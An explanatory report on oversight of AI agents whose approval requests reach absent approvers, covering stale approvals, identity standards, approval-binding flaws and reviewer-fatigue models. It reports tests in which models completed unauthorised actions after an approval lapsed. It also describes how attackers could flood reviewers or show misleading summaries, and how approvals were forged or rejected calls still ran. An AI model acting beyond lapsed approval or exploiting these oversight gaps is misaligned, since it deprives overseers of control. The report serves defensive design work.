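# Human oversight of AI agents when the approver is absent from the session

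## What it means to approve an agent's action from outside the session

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, such as sending email, running commands or making payments. Many agents pause before a sensitive action and ask a person, called the approver, to allow or refuse it. The approver was once almost always the user sitting in front of the agent. Now the request often reaches someone in a meeting or on a train, who reads it on a phone and never saw the work that led up to it. People disagree about whether that person's approval counts as human oversight, in practice or in law.

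A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, including the instructions, tool results and intermediate steps it accumulates. When an agent handles a customer's complaint, for example, the session includes the conversation with the customer, the order record, the refund policy the agent looked up and the steps that led to its proposal. An approver outside the session sees none of this except what the approval request contains.

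Sessions can also continue over several sittings. In its release notes for 10 September, OpenAI (2026) announced a public beta of tools for building agents with "durable sessions", which continue work across many exchanges. OpenAI's software handles recovery after a failure and "context compaction", which condenses the accumulated record so the model can keep working from it. When an agent asks for approval after a long run, its working record may therefore be missing some of the early detail.

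### How the approver came to be elsewhere

Some earlier agents relied on the user being present. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, it entered a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it actively. Such supervision is reasonable for a two-minute task but makes little sense for one that takes all afternoon, because a user who has to watch the whole time gains little by delegating it.

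Frequent prompts cause similar trouble. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works by default inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands. It needs the user's approval for anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that these limits frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible, and that users respond by switching to a mode with no enforced limits. OpenAI therefore added a second AI agent that answers the permission requests in the user's place.

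Using a reviewing agent greatly reduces the human workload. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 crossed the sandbox boundary, and each would have interrupted a user in manual mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and the other three ended with a question to the user. Users were therefore interrupted for only one in 240 of the requests, though Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios vary with the use and the configuration. The snapshot doesn't measure how well anyone judged the three remaining cases. These were probably harder than average, since the reviewer had already refused them and Codex had found no alternative, and the questions may well have reached someone who had no reason to be following the session.

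Always-on agents are designed to work even when the user is absent. OpenAI's dots are a current example, and the phrase "always-on agents" comes from their launch announcement, *Introducing dots* (OpenAI, 29 September 2026). Each dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and plugins link it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Its user can message it in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. When nobody is talking to it, a dot looks through the connected apps for useful work, using tools that can read but not change anything. Users can write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, and can watch and redirect work in progress through an Activity View. Users must always do some jobs themselves, such as changing a password. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) also lists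 a separate check before a dot acts among the safeguards.

In several of OpenAI's own examples, a dot waits for its user's approval before acting. In one demonstration, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, suggests two deliveries with prices, and holds the order until the user approves it. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes another example, in which an early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once the tester had agreed. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television goes on sale for 300 dollars less than its owner paid a few weeks earlier. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy, then starts a refund request "once you approve". The user who wants dinner will presumably answer at once, but the television's owner might not answer until the next morning, when the sale could be over.

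### A refund that waits five and a half hours

Businesses are using agents for customer service under similar rules. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product that provides customer-service agents. The business using it defines what the agents may do, which steps require approval, and when an agent must hand the case to a member of staff. On OpenAI's own English-language telephone support line, Presence resolves 75% of incoming issues without human assistance.

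Suppose a shop runs an agent of this kind. At 14:00 the agent works out that the shop owes a customer 480 dollars, the full price of a faulty order, and asks for permission to refund it. The request goes to a manager who is out for the afternoon. Meanwhile, a colleague refunds part of the order by hand after the customer gets in touch again. At 19:30 the manager opens the request on a phone, finds it reasonable and approves it. If the agent then pays the 480 dollars, the customer receives more than the order cost.

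The manager has given a stale approval, meaning one that takes effect after the facts it rested on have changed. Nobody was careless. The request, including the amount, was correct when the agent wrote it, and the manager had the authority to approve it. Reading the whole session would not have helped, because the session stopped at 14:00 and the partial refund came later. An absent approver therefore lacks both the context of the session and knowledge of what has happened since it paused, and better summaries can supply only the context.

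### Four points at which a person can decide

The same refund can come under human control in other ways. They differ mainly in when the person decides.

| Arrangement | When the person decides | The refund under this arrangement | What the person is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live permission prompt | During the session, within seconds or minutes | The manager follows the conversation and answers at 14:01 | Details, if the prompts come too often to read |
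| Asynchronous approval | Later than the request, from outside the session | The manager answers on a phone at 19:30 | The session's context, and whatever has changed since 14:00 |
| Authority given in advance | Before the agent reaches the action | The manager has already allowed refunds up to 500 dollars | The particulars of this order |
| Review afterwards | After the action is complete | The manager reads a list of the day's refunds | The chance to refuse, since only a reversal remains |

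Authority given in advance may cover a whole class of actions or a single task. A standing rule, such as a Custom Rule in Dots, allows a certain kind of action, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask first. With plan approval, a person accepts or rejects the agent's whole plan before it starts. Most products mix the arrangements. For example, a user's rule that a dot must ask before buying anything creates a series of later requests for approval, some of which will reach the user away from the work.

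In asynchronous approval, unless the software marks the delay or checks the order again, the manager has little sign that a question has gone out of date. Standing rules and after-the-fact review don't share this weakness, because a manager who writes a 500-dollar rule knows they won't see the individual cases, and one who reads the day's list knows the money has already been spent. A manager who opens a request at 19:30 sees a present-tense question with an approve button under it, much like a live prompt.

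AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an essay from a design group, sorts actions by stakes and reversibility and assigns each kind a form of oversight. Reversible, low-stakes actions go ahead, with an undo available. Reversible, high-stakes actions go into a digest that someone reads later. A rule decides irreversible, low-stakes actions, and a live human judges only irreversible, high-stakes ones. The scheme has no place for an approver who answers five hours late. The refund also shows that actions can be hard to sort. A shop can ask for an overpayment back, so the action is reversible in principle, but the shop may not get the money, and asking will annoy a customer who has already had one faulty order.

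### When a yes counts as oversight

For an approval to work as oversight, the approver has to notice the request, understand it and have the authority to refuse it, and the refusal or correction still has to change the outcome. These conditions are easy to state and surprisingly easy to fail one at a time. (European law sets tests that overlap with them without matching them.)

The manager noticed the request after the customer had waited five and a half hours, but didn't have enough information to understand it. The phone shows an amount, a name and perhaps a line of explanation. From these the manager can tell that the shop gives refunds of this kind, but not whether this one is still due.

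Authority to refuse depends partly on rank and partly on how difficult it is to refuse. A manager may have the formal power to say no but find it awkward to use when a customer is waiting and there is no quick way to ask the agent for its reasons. A manager who is always expected to say yes may have no real power to refuse.

The manager could still change the outcome because the agent had paused, so rejecting the request at 19:30 would have kept the money in the shop's account. But if the manager knows about the partial refund, the right answer is to pay only the remainder, and a screen with two buttons doesn't offer that option. Some toolkits do allow corrections. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers plain confirmation for simple cases and, for the rest, hands control to a person who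 can change the details or add context before anything runs.

It is therefore useful to distinguish authorisation, which means that the right person approved the action, from oversight, which means that the approval reflects a judgement about the action. The manager's approval at 19:30 provided authorisation but very little oversight. By contrast, the colleague who made the partial refund knows exactly why 480 dollars is too much but has no say over the request.

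Software is good at establishing authorisation because it can verify who answered, on which device and when. Standards such as CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), which lets software ask a person for consent on a separate device, exist for this purpose. Logs contain much less evidence of the approver's judgement. Apart from the response time, an approval looks nearly the same in a log whether the person spent ten minutes checking the request or answered it on a crowded train. This is one reason a company can have a complete record of approvals and still not know whether anybody was overseeing its agents.

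### Where companies and researchers differ

Identity providers, the companies whose software establishes who a user is and what that user has permitted, present remote approval as a way of keeping people in control. The agent cannot take the sensitive step until a verified person allows it, wherever that person is, and the decision is recorded. Makers of agents describe approval similarly. OpenAI, for example, put its material on action review and approvals for Dots under the heading "You're always in control". This is a fair claim about authorisation, and the pause matters, because without it the agent could have paid at 14:00 with no person involved. But in the refund case, the shop would still have overpaid even though every part of such a system would have worked as its makers intended.

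Other companies want people to see fewer approval requests. Microsoft, responding to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents, argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. In their own responses, Anthropic and Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability, meaning that people scrutinise requests less as they answer many that are nearly all harmless. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority takes a compatible position in its governance framework for agents, asking organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints. It lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries that the user has set.

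Attention is a strong reason to escalate less, since a manager who gets two requests a day is more likely to read them than one who gets two hundred. But it is hard to decide which requests to escalate. Many businesses would set the threshold above a 480-dollar refund, and at 14:00 the refund looked ordinary. It became a mistake because of something that happened afterwards, so no sorting at the time of the request could have caught it. An absent approver with a shorter queue also sees no more of the session than before.

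A more pessimistic view is that using agents makes overseers less vigilant. Anthropic wrote in the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, the safety report it published with the model, that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users natural incentives to provide less of it. On this view, badly designed prompts are only part of the problem, because users have more reason to stop checking as agents improve. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this. They anticipate attacks that induce approval fatigue, and others that show a reviewer a harmless-looking summary and rely on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much. Someone following the session might notice that such a summary doesn't fit the work, but an approver on a phone may have only the summary to go on.

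Anthropic's measurements of agents in use are more encouraging. Experienced users let more actions through automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that oversight changes form as people gain experience. This pattern may not hold for absent approvers, who can hardly interrupt work they are not watching.

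## How an approval request reaches an absent person and returns to the agent

Two pieces of software handle the request between 14:00, when the shop's agent stops, and 19:30, when the manager answers. An agent framework, the toolkit that runs the model and its tools, holds the unfinished refund. An identity provider contacts the manager, checks who is answering and passes the answer back. Approval steps are common. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running. The process can go wrong if the refund that goes out differs from the one the manager approved, or if the approved refund no longer makes sense by the time it goes out.

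### Holding the refund

A language model can only request a payment. It produces a tool call that names a function and supplies its arguments (here an order number and 480 dollars), and the framework runs the function. The framework can therefore stop a call without relying on the model.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's Agents SDK, describes how a run stops for approval. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under a condition written in code, such as a refund above 100 dollars. When the model calls that tool, the SDK checks for a stored decision. If it finds none, it records a pending approval and doesn't run the call. The run stops at the end of the turn, and the developer's application receives a list of all pending approvals.

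The application then saves the state of the run as text in a database, so no server has to stay on while the manager is out. At 19:30 it loads the state, marks the refund as approved or rejected, and resumes the run from where it stopped. A rejection can include a message for the model. The SDK also has an "always approve" option, which applies to the same tool for the rest of the run and is preserved in the saved state. A manager who chose this option for a 480-dollar refund would also approve every later refund in that run, whatever the amount. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends limiting lasting approvals to a specific command, resource or pattern of arguments.

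If a developer updates the agent during a long wait for approval, the saved state may not work with the new code. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state and installing two versions of the SDK side by side.

Amazon's version uses a callback. The workflow issues a task token, a string that identifies the paused step, and stops. A separate approval application receives the token, shows the manager the request, and returns the token with a success or failure result. The manager never handles the token, so the shop relies on the application's login to establish who answered. AWS also tells developers to store the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the likely consequences before they notify the reviewer. This record gives a manager who missed the session the context as of 14:00, but doesn't include later changes.

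Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approvals that can wait for months or years. Its sample expense workflow allows seven days, and a companion example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. The expense workflow checks that the claim is valid, waits for approval, and then processes the claim as it stood before the wait, without checking it again.

Cloudflare uses a slightly different method for agents that write small programs to call their tools. The software records the pending call and its arguments, then stops the program. After approval, it runs the same program again from the beginning, but takes the results of finished calls from a log so that they aren't repeated. This means that if the program looked up the order at 14:00, it still uses the 14:00 result when it runs again at 19:30.

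The pause depends on reliable storage. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports tests of Deep Agents, a toolkit for longer tasks. A pending request survived a restart when the software kept the same saved state and conversation thread. When the store was empty, the work was lost. An approval sent on the wrong thread left the requests on both threads waiting.

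The same tests found that a call could run after being rejected. One form of review in LangChain's software records a rejection as a message and relies on a later routing step to block the call. When a route bypassed that step, the rejected call ran, and a manager who had tapped "reject" would have no reason to suspect it. The same failure occurred in Deep Agents, which uses the same form of review.

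*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design in which the software saves the whole call as a snapshot and the agent works on other tasks while it waits for approval. This is efficient, but the agent can then change the facts on which its own pending request depends.

### Reaching the manager's phone

For the trip to the phone, several identity providers use CIBA. Some vendor guides, including WorkOS's *How to add human approval to async AI agent actions* (2026), call it RFC 9126, but that number belongs to a different standard, Pushed Authorization Requests. CIBA comes from the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for logging in and giving consent online. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out the steps:

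1. The shop's software, which the standard calls the client, contacts the identity provider directly, without going through anyone's browser. It states the kind of access it wants (the scope) and gives exactly one hint about whom to ask, such as an email address. It may add a binding message, a secret user code and a preferred expiry time.
2. The provider replies immediately with a request identifier, the number of seconds for which it is valid, and often a minimum interval between status checks. The default interval is five seconds.
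3. The provider contacts the manager's phone, confirms the manager's identity and obtains a decision. The standard leaves the channel open.
4. The client collects the result. If the manager agreed, it receives an access token, a digital pass that it presents to the payment system. Otherwise it receives an error for a refusal or an expired request.

When the client registers with the provider, it selects one of three modes for getting the result. In poll mode, the client checks repeatedly. In ping mode, the provider notifies the client when there is a result, and the client then fetches it. In push mode, the provider sends the tokens directly. Polling every five seconds from 14:00 to 19:30 would take 3,960 checks, so a business that expects long waits has good reason to prefer ping. *Financial-grade API* (Tonge, Heenan and colleagues, 2019), a stricter draft profile for financial services,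 rules out push because it departs from the usual way of collecting tokens and may have undiscovered security problems.

Auth0, an identity provider, sells this flow for AI agents. By default, it sends the notice to Auth0's phone app. A business can use email instead, though Auth0 considers email more vulnerable to phishing.

The usual expiry times are too short for a manager who is out for the afternoon. In the CIBA specification's sample response, the request expires after 120 seconds. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity scheme, uses a default of 300 seconds. With that default, the refund request would expire at 14:05 and the manager would find nothing to approve at 19:30, although the framework might still be holding the run. The client can ask for a longer period, such as six hours, but the provider doesn't have to grant it.

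These short times make more sense given the uses Fernandez and colleagues had in mind. Their examples are a caller speaking to a call centre, a customer at a bank counter and a shopper at a payment terminal. In each one, the user is away from the software that makes the request only in that they hold a different device, and they are already waiting for the request.

### The check that an absent approver loses

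In the CIBA specification, the binding message is a short text shown on both devices so that the user can see that the request on the phone belongs to the transaction on the other screen. The specification's sample value is "W4SCT". Some companies use the field to describe what the user is approving. WorkOS suggests the text "Approve refund of $240 to order #8821", and ConnectID requires a readable statement of purpose.

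Tonge and colleagues illustrate the check with a payment terminal. The terminal and the shopper's phone each display a code, and the shopper confirms that the codes match before approving. A fraudster could start a second request in the shopper's name at the same moment, and without the comparison the shopper might approve the wrong one. If the two requests are for similar access, comparing the codes may be the only way to tell them apart.

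The manager on the train has only one screen. The agent runs on a server and may not display anything, so there is no second code to compare. A clear description of the refund is still useful, probably more useful than "W4SCT", but it doesn't replace the comparison, because a false request can be described just as clearly.

CIBA's user code works poorly when the approver is absent. The code is a secret the user gives the client to keep strangers from sending requests to the user's phone. The client must not store it and should ask the user for it each time. An agent that needs an absent manager's approval would therefore have to contact the manager for the code before it could send the request.

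### Carrying the amount and the payee

The description shown on the approver's phone doesn't limit what the client can do afterwards. In the WorkOS example, the manager reads "refund of $240", but the scope is "payments:write", a general permission to make payments. The guide says the payment system should reject any other use of the token. But a scope like this contains no amount, so a payment system that checked only the scope couldn't tell a $240 refund from a $420 one.

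*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, or RAR (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), lets a client send structured details in place of a broad scope, including through CIBA. Its main example is a bank transfer with fields for the amount, the currency, and the payee's name and account. A shop could define a similar type for refunds and send the order number, the amount of 480 dollars and the customer's account.

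The provider uses these details to ask for consent, and makes the approved details available to the payment system, often inside the token itself. The payment system can then refuse a refund that doesn't match. The user may also grant less than the client requested, so a well-designed screen could let the manager approve a smaller refund. (Payment mandates sign similar fields in advance.)

Lodderstedt and colleagues leave each business to decide how RAR's details should look on the screen, and the payment system has to enforce them. The client also needs the list of fields a given system expects, and the standard has no method for looking them up. Zehavi's (2026) draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes one, but for now businesses agree on the fields privately. Auth0 treats RAR as optional in a CIBA flow, so a product can offer remote approval and still send the phone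 little more than a sentence.

### Does the approval cover this exact refund?

Once the approval returns to the framework, it should apply only to one refund of 480 dollars to one customer. The usual method is to store a fingerprint of the approved tool call, a short code computed from its contents, and compare it with the fingerprint of the call about to run. If anyone has changed the amount, the fingerprints differ.

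Frameworks vary a lot in how strictly they bind an approval to the action that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks and were able to test this binding in eight mechanisms. Three, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, bound the approval to the exact action, one did so in part, and four allowed the arguments to be changed after approval. The audit tested software with no people involved, so its results apply equally to present and absent approvers, though a long wait leaves more time for something to alter the saved state.

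Published security notices suggest such mismatches also happen in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 flaws, since fixed, from three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

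An approval should also work only once. Suppose the payment system stops responding just after the framework sends the refund. The agent can't tell whether the customer has the money, and trying again under the same approval could pay the customer twice. In the permission language that *Agenra* (2026) presents, an attempt uses up the approval even when the tool fails. The drawback is that if the refund did fail, the manager has to be asked again and may take another five hours to answer. CIBA also retires a request identifier once the client has exchanged it for a token. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, single use depended on the saved state of the run, and restoring an older copy made the approval usable again.

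Neither safeguard would have stopped the shop from overpaying, because the agent requested 480 dollars, the manager approved that amount, and the framework paid it once. *Agent-First Tool API* presents resuming from the exact saved call as a way to prevent the arguments from changing. But this refund's arguments needed to change, so exact binding can even preserve the mistake.

### Checking the facts again

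Suppose the colleague refunded 120 dollars at 16:10, leaving 360 still to pay. The afternoon then goes one of two ways.

| Time | If the software never rechecks | If the software rechecks when it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent asks to refund 480 dollars | The same, and the request records that earlier refunds total zero |
| 16:10 | A colleague refunds 120 dollars by hand | The same |
| 19:30 | The manager approves 480 dollars | The same |
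| Moments later | The shop pays 480 dollars, so the customer has received 600 for a 480-dollar order | The order shows an earlier refund of 120 dollars, so the payment stops and the agent asks about the remaining 360 |

Some common frameworks behave as the middle column describes unless a developer adds a check. Santos-Grueiro found that neither LangChain's approval software nor OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, rechecks the approval policy or outside facts when an approved call runs. OpenAI's SDK checks at that point that the decision matches the call and its arguments, but that check would pass in this case.

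Several research designs recheck an action after approval, but they check different things. In *Right to History* (2026), an approved action goes through the whole permission process again, because the agent's status or permissions may have changed during the wait. *Faramesh* (2026) treats the human's approval as one more fact about the current situation and then applies all of its rules again. This would catch the refund if the shop had a rule capping total refunds at the order's price. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties the approval to the state of the records at the time. In its example, which is close to the shop's, someone approves an invoice, the business then blocks the vendor, and the old approval no longer works.

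Santos-Grueiro gives the most precise definition of a valid approval. Leaving aside format and signatures, an action may go ahead only if there is a justification J for which

Live(J) ∧ Current(J) ∧ Ready(J) ∧ Bound(J) ∧ Eligible(J)

is true at the moment the action takes effect. For the refund, "live" means that nobody has withdrawn the manager's approval, and "current" that the facts behind it still hold, including the zero in earlier refunds. "Ready" means that any earlier step, such as inspecting the returned goods, is complete. "Bound" means that the payment is the same 480 dollars to the same customer, and "eligible" that nobody has cancelled the run. At 19:30 the refund meets every condition except "current".

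A single approval J has to pass all five tests. Suppose the manager approves a refund, a colleague edits the order, and the manager approves the refund for the edited order but then withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still live but is out of date because of the edit, while the up-to-date approval has been withdrawn. Software that checked separately for a live approval and an up-to-date approval would find one of each and wrongly pay the refund.

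If the software checks the order and pays two seconds later, the colleague could make a refund in between. Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the check inside the operation that records the payment, so nothing can happen between the two. When one service stores approvals and another stores orders, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action. This leaves a small gap, because a reservation can remain valid until it expires, even if the approval has been withdrawn.

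Even a capable agent may act on an approval that no longer holds if nothing alerts it to the change. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks in which an approval or a relevant fact changed partway through. The instructions allowed the agent to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. With no signal of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. A plain notice of the change reduced these counts to one and zero, respectively. When the models instead had a tool for checking the status, GPT-5.6 Sol usually used it and completed an unauthorised action in only two runs, but Sonnet still did so in 22.

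The test was harsh in that no ordinary lookup would have revealed the change in most of the silent runs. But in the 14 where a lookup would have helped, GPT-5.6 Sol still went wrong eight times and Sonnet nine. The changes also came during short automated runs, without a person taking hours to reply, so the results don't measure how often a late approval goes wrong. That depends on the length of the wait and on how often the facts change. The results do suggest telling the agent about changes directly instead of relying on it to look. Even this wouldn't help in some approval flows, such as those in the LangChain tests, where the model had no turn between the change and the action and so couldn't object.

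In Santos-Grueiro's measurements, the recheck added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of around 50 milliseconds. Deciding in advance which facts matter is harder. The shop has to have listed earlier refunds as a fact to check, and that check would have found nothing if the colleague had sent a replacement product through a separate delivery system. If the shop instead cancels the approval after any change to the order, the manager will get the same question again when a colleague adds a note about the customer's phone number. With many such notes, managers would soon learn to approve requests without reading them.

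### Late answers and partial answers

A short expiry would also have prevented the overpayment, but only by rejecting every late answer, including the correct ones. Expiry limits an approval's age without checking whether anything has changed. It is a reasonable fallback for facts that nobody thought to list, but a system that lets people answer in the evening also needs the recheck.

When nobody answers, the sources mostly agree that the action shouldn't go ahead. *Right to History* treats a timeout as a rejection. AWS recommends passing the request to a second or more senior reviewer, or defaulting to a safe option, usually blocking the action. In CIBA, an expired request gives no access, and the client has to start again. WorkOS advises against repeating the request automatically because the task may have changed in the meantime. This seems right, since resending the 14:00 text would give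 the manager a new deadline without updating the facts.

Blocking also has drawbacks. The customer with the faulty order gets no refund that evening, and escalation may pass the decision to someone who knows even less about the order than the manager does. A late refund is an annoyance, but a delay could be serious if the agent was asking to shut down a failing server.

If the manager knows about the 120 dollars and can edit the amount to 360, the software has to bind the approval to the edited refund, because the original fingerprint no longer matches. With OpenAI's approve-or-reject flow, the manager could reject the request with a message about the earlier refund. The agent would then have to work out the new amount and ask again, and the second request might arrive after the manager had put the phone away.

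### What the record can prove

AWS recommends logging the decision, the action under review, the reviewer's identity, and the times of the notification and the response. Cloudflare's sample audit table has columns for the workflow, the decision, the person, the time and an optional reason, but not for the text the person saw. Cloudflare's sample approval button also enters "admin" as the approver regardless of who presses it, so a developer who copies the example has to connect it to a real login to record who approved the action.

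An outsider may have trouble relying on such records. Kodathala and colleagues judged that none of the ten frameworks produces a signed approval that a third party could verify. The frameworks store an approval as an ordinary value in the saved run, so someone with access to the storage could edit it. *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a critical flaw that let attackers forge approvals in one agent framework.

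Identity standards provide better evidence. A CIBA provider, which operates outside the agent's framework, authenticates the person. Tonge and colleagues require the client to sign each request so that the provider can keep it for a later audit. With RAR, the record can also include the exact amount and payee. A system can go further by having the manager's phone sign a fingerprint of the refund with a passkey, a secret key that the phone protects. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the approval for that refund came from that phone.

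Even a signature doesn't show what was on the manager's screen. Kodathala and colleagues point out that the phone signs the fingerprint without displaying it, so the manager sees only what the approval page shows. If the agent wrote the text on that page, the manager has approved the agent's description of the refund. The page's designers can avoid this by building the text directly from the tool call. The page must still be trustworthy, because a malicious one could display one refund and have the phone sign another. The record therefore shows that the manager's phone approved a particular refund, and when, but it shows what the manager saw only if nobody tampered with the page.

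Even if the page was trustworthy, the shop could not prove that the manager had understood the request or considered whether anyone had already paid part of it.

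## What models of reviewer attention and delay predict

Researchers have modeled how an approver's limited attention runs out. These models describe reviewers who are at work and handle requests as they arrive. Some of the predictions change for an approver who is away, such as a manager answering from a train.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a coding agent whose actions pass through a guard, which is software that either lets an action run or escalates it to a person. The guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those that reach a threshold, so a lower threshold means more requests. Turan assumes that the person becomes less reliable as the requests add up:

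r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the request's place in the person's workload, so ℓ = 50 for the 50th review. Reliability, r(ℓ), is the chance that the person catches a dangerous action at that point. C is the number of requests the person can review before tiring. Each review beyond C lowers r(ℓ) by the slope, which Turan sets at 0.02, until r(ℓ) reaches its floor, r_min = 0.2.

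If C is 25, the person catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Reliability falls to 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 at the 50th request and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th. From then on, the person approves four out of five dangerous actions.

Turan ran this formula on 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of them dangerous, at every possible threshold.

| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
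|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, escalating every action is worse than escalating only some. A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because a tired person approves it. A higher escalation rate reduces the first risk but increases the second.

Extra requests do harm when harmless ones arrive first and use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one appears. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one bad request among many harmless ones. Even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, which is better than letting them all run. The formula also implies, though Turan doesn't test it, that a guard which put the riskiest requests first would lose nothing by adding the others at the end.

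Turan says that the shape of the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Nobody has fitted that curve to real people approving agents' actions. The model also treats a fresh reviewer as perfect, so real reviewers would probably let more through. Turan alone labelled the 125 actions, chose mostly hard cases, and counted 52 actions as dangerous that only needed a person's approval. A careful reviewer might allow some of those, so the 42% isn't an estimate of how often harm would occur. Actual catch rates, meaning the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that reviewers block, have to come from experiments.

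Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had three AI personas (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance) label the same actions in place of human raters. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. If human managers differ this much, a shop that passes a late request to a second manager may get a different answer on the same facts.

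### Rest and warm-up

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* trained software to decide which images to classify itself and which to send to an expert. They also simulated their experts, but used a different curve, in which accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped path. In one example it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. Accuracy on images isn't the same as a catch rate, but a tired expert in this model is clearly much more useful than one at Turan's floor of 20%. With a higher floor, escalating everything would do less damage.

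The models also differ on how rest affects reviewers. In Turan's formula, the workload only grows. Zhang and colleagues assume almost no recovery within a session but reset fatigue between sessions, as a night's sleep might. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who answers 125 requests in one sitting has an average reliability of just under one half. If the same reviewer answered 25 a day for five days and recovered each night, Turan's formula would give a reliability of 1 throughout, but some requests would wait for days.

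### A busy reviewer who checks less

People may also check less without being tired at all. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews drafts written by AI. A reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance exceeds

θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time to everything else in the queue, K is the loss if an error escapes, and κ measures how quickly checking reduces the risk. When the queue grows, θ rises, so a sensible reviewer passes more drafts unchecked and spends less time on the rest.

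In the worked example, a reviewer checks drafts whose chance of error is above a threshold, which is about 11% when the mix of drafts is ordinary. When risky drafts become more common, they take up more review time, the queue gets longer, and the threshold rises to 33%. The reviewer would then skip a draft with a 20% chance of error. The numbers are illustrative, and a serious irreversible action would have a higher K and so a lower threshold. But the model explains how scrutiny could fall when it is most useful, even if reviewers are not lazy or tired.

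Waiting times also rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. The average wait grows with ρ/(1 − ρ) as more work arrives, where ρ is the share of capacity in use. That factor is 1 when reviewers are busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. At 100% or more, the queue grows without limit.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed limit on total review time, such as 100 hours a week, to protect the quality of each review. This doesn't limit the backlog. If 110 hours of work arrive each week, the backlog grows by ten hours a week, and after ten weeks a new request waits about a week.

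### What a delay adds

The effect of delay is easy to estimate roughly. The figures here are an illustration, not measurements from any shop.

Little's law, the subject of a chapter by Little and Graves, in *Little's Law*, relates the average number of items waiting to the average time they wait:

number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

If agents send a manager four requests an hour and each waits 5.5 hours on average, 22 are waiting at a typical moment.

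For the chance that a request has gone out of date, suppose that relevant changes occur independently of each other at a steady average rate μ. The chance of at least one change during a wait of length t is then

1 − exp(−μt)

If relevant changes occur at random at an average rate of one a day, the chance of at least one during a 5.5-hour wait is 1 − exp(−5.5/24), or about 20%. Lecture slides on web search from Duke University make the same assumption about changes to web pages. Search engines have a similar problem, because pages can change after the search engine stores a copy. *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina, 1999) covers this problem, using data from 270 websites.

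| Average wait | Requests waiting, at four an hour | Chance that the facts have changed after that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Fewer than one | 0.3% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 4% |
| 5.5 hours | 22 | 20% |
| 24 hours | 96 | 63% |

Absent managers also tend to answer in batches, which the averages don't show. If a manager opens the queue once every 11 hours and clears it all, requests still wait 5.5 hours on average, but the manager finds 44 of them each time. With a capacity of 25, reliability under Turan's formula would be 0.62 by the last request. About nine of the 44 requests would rest on facts that had changed by the time the manager answered.

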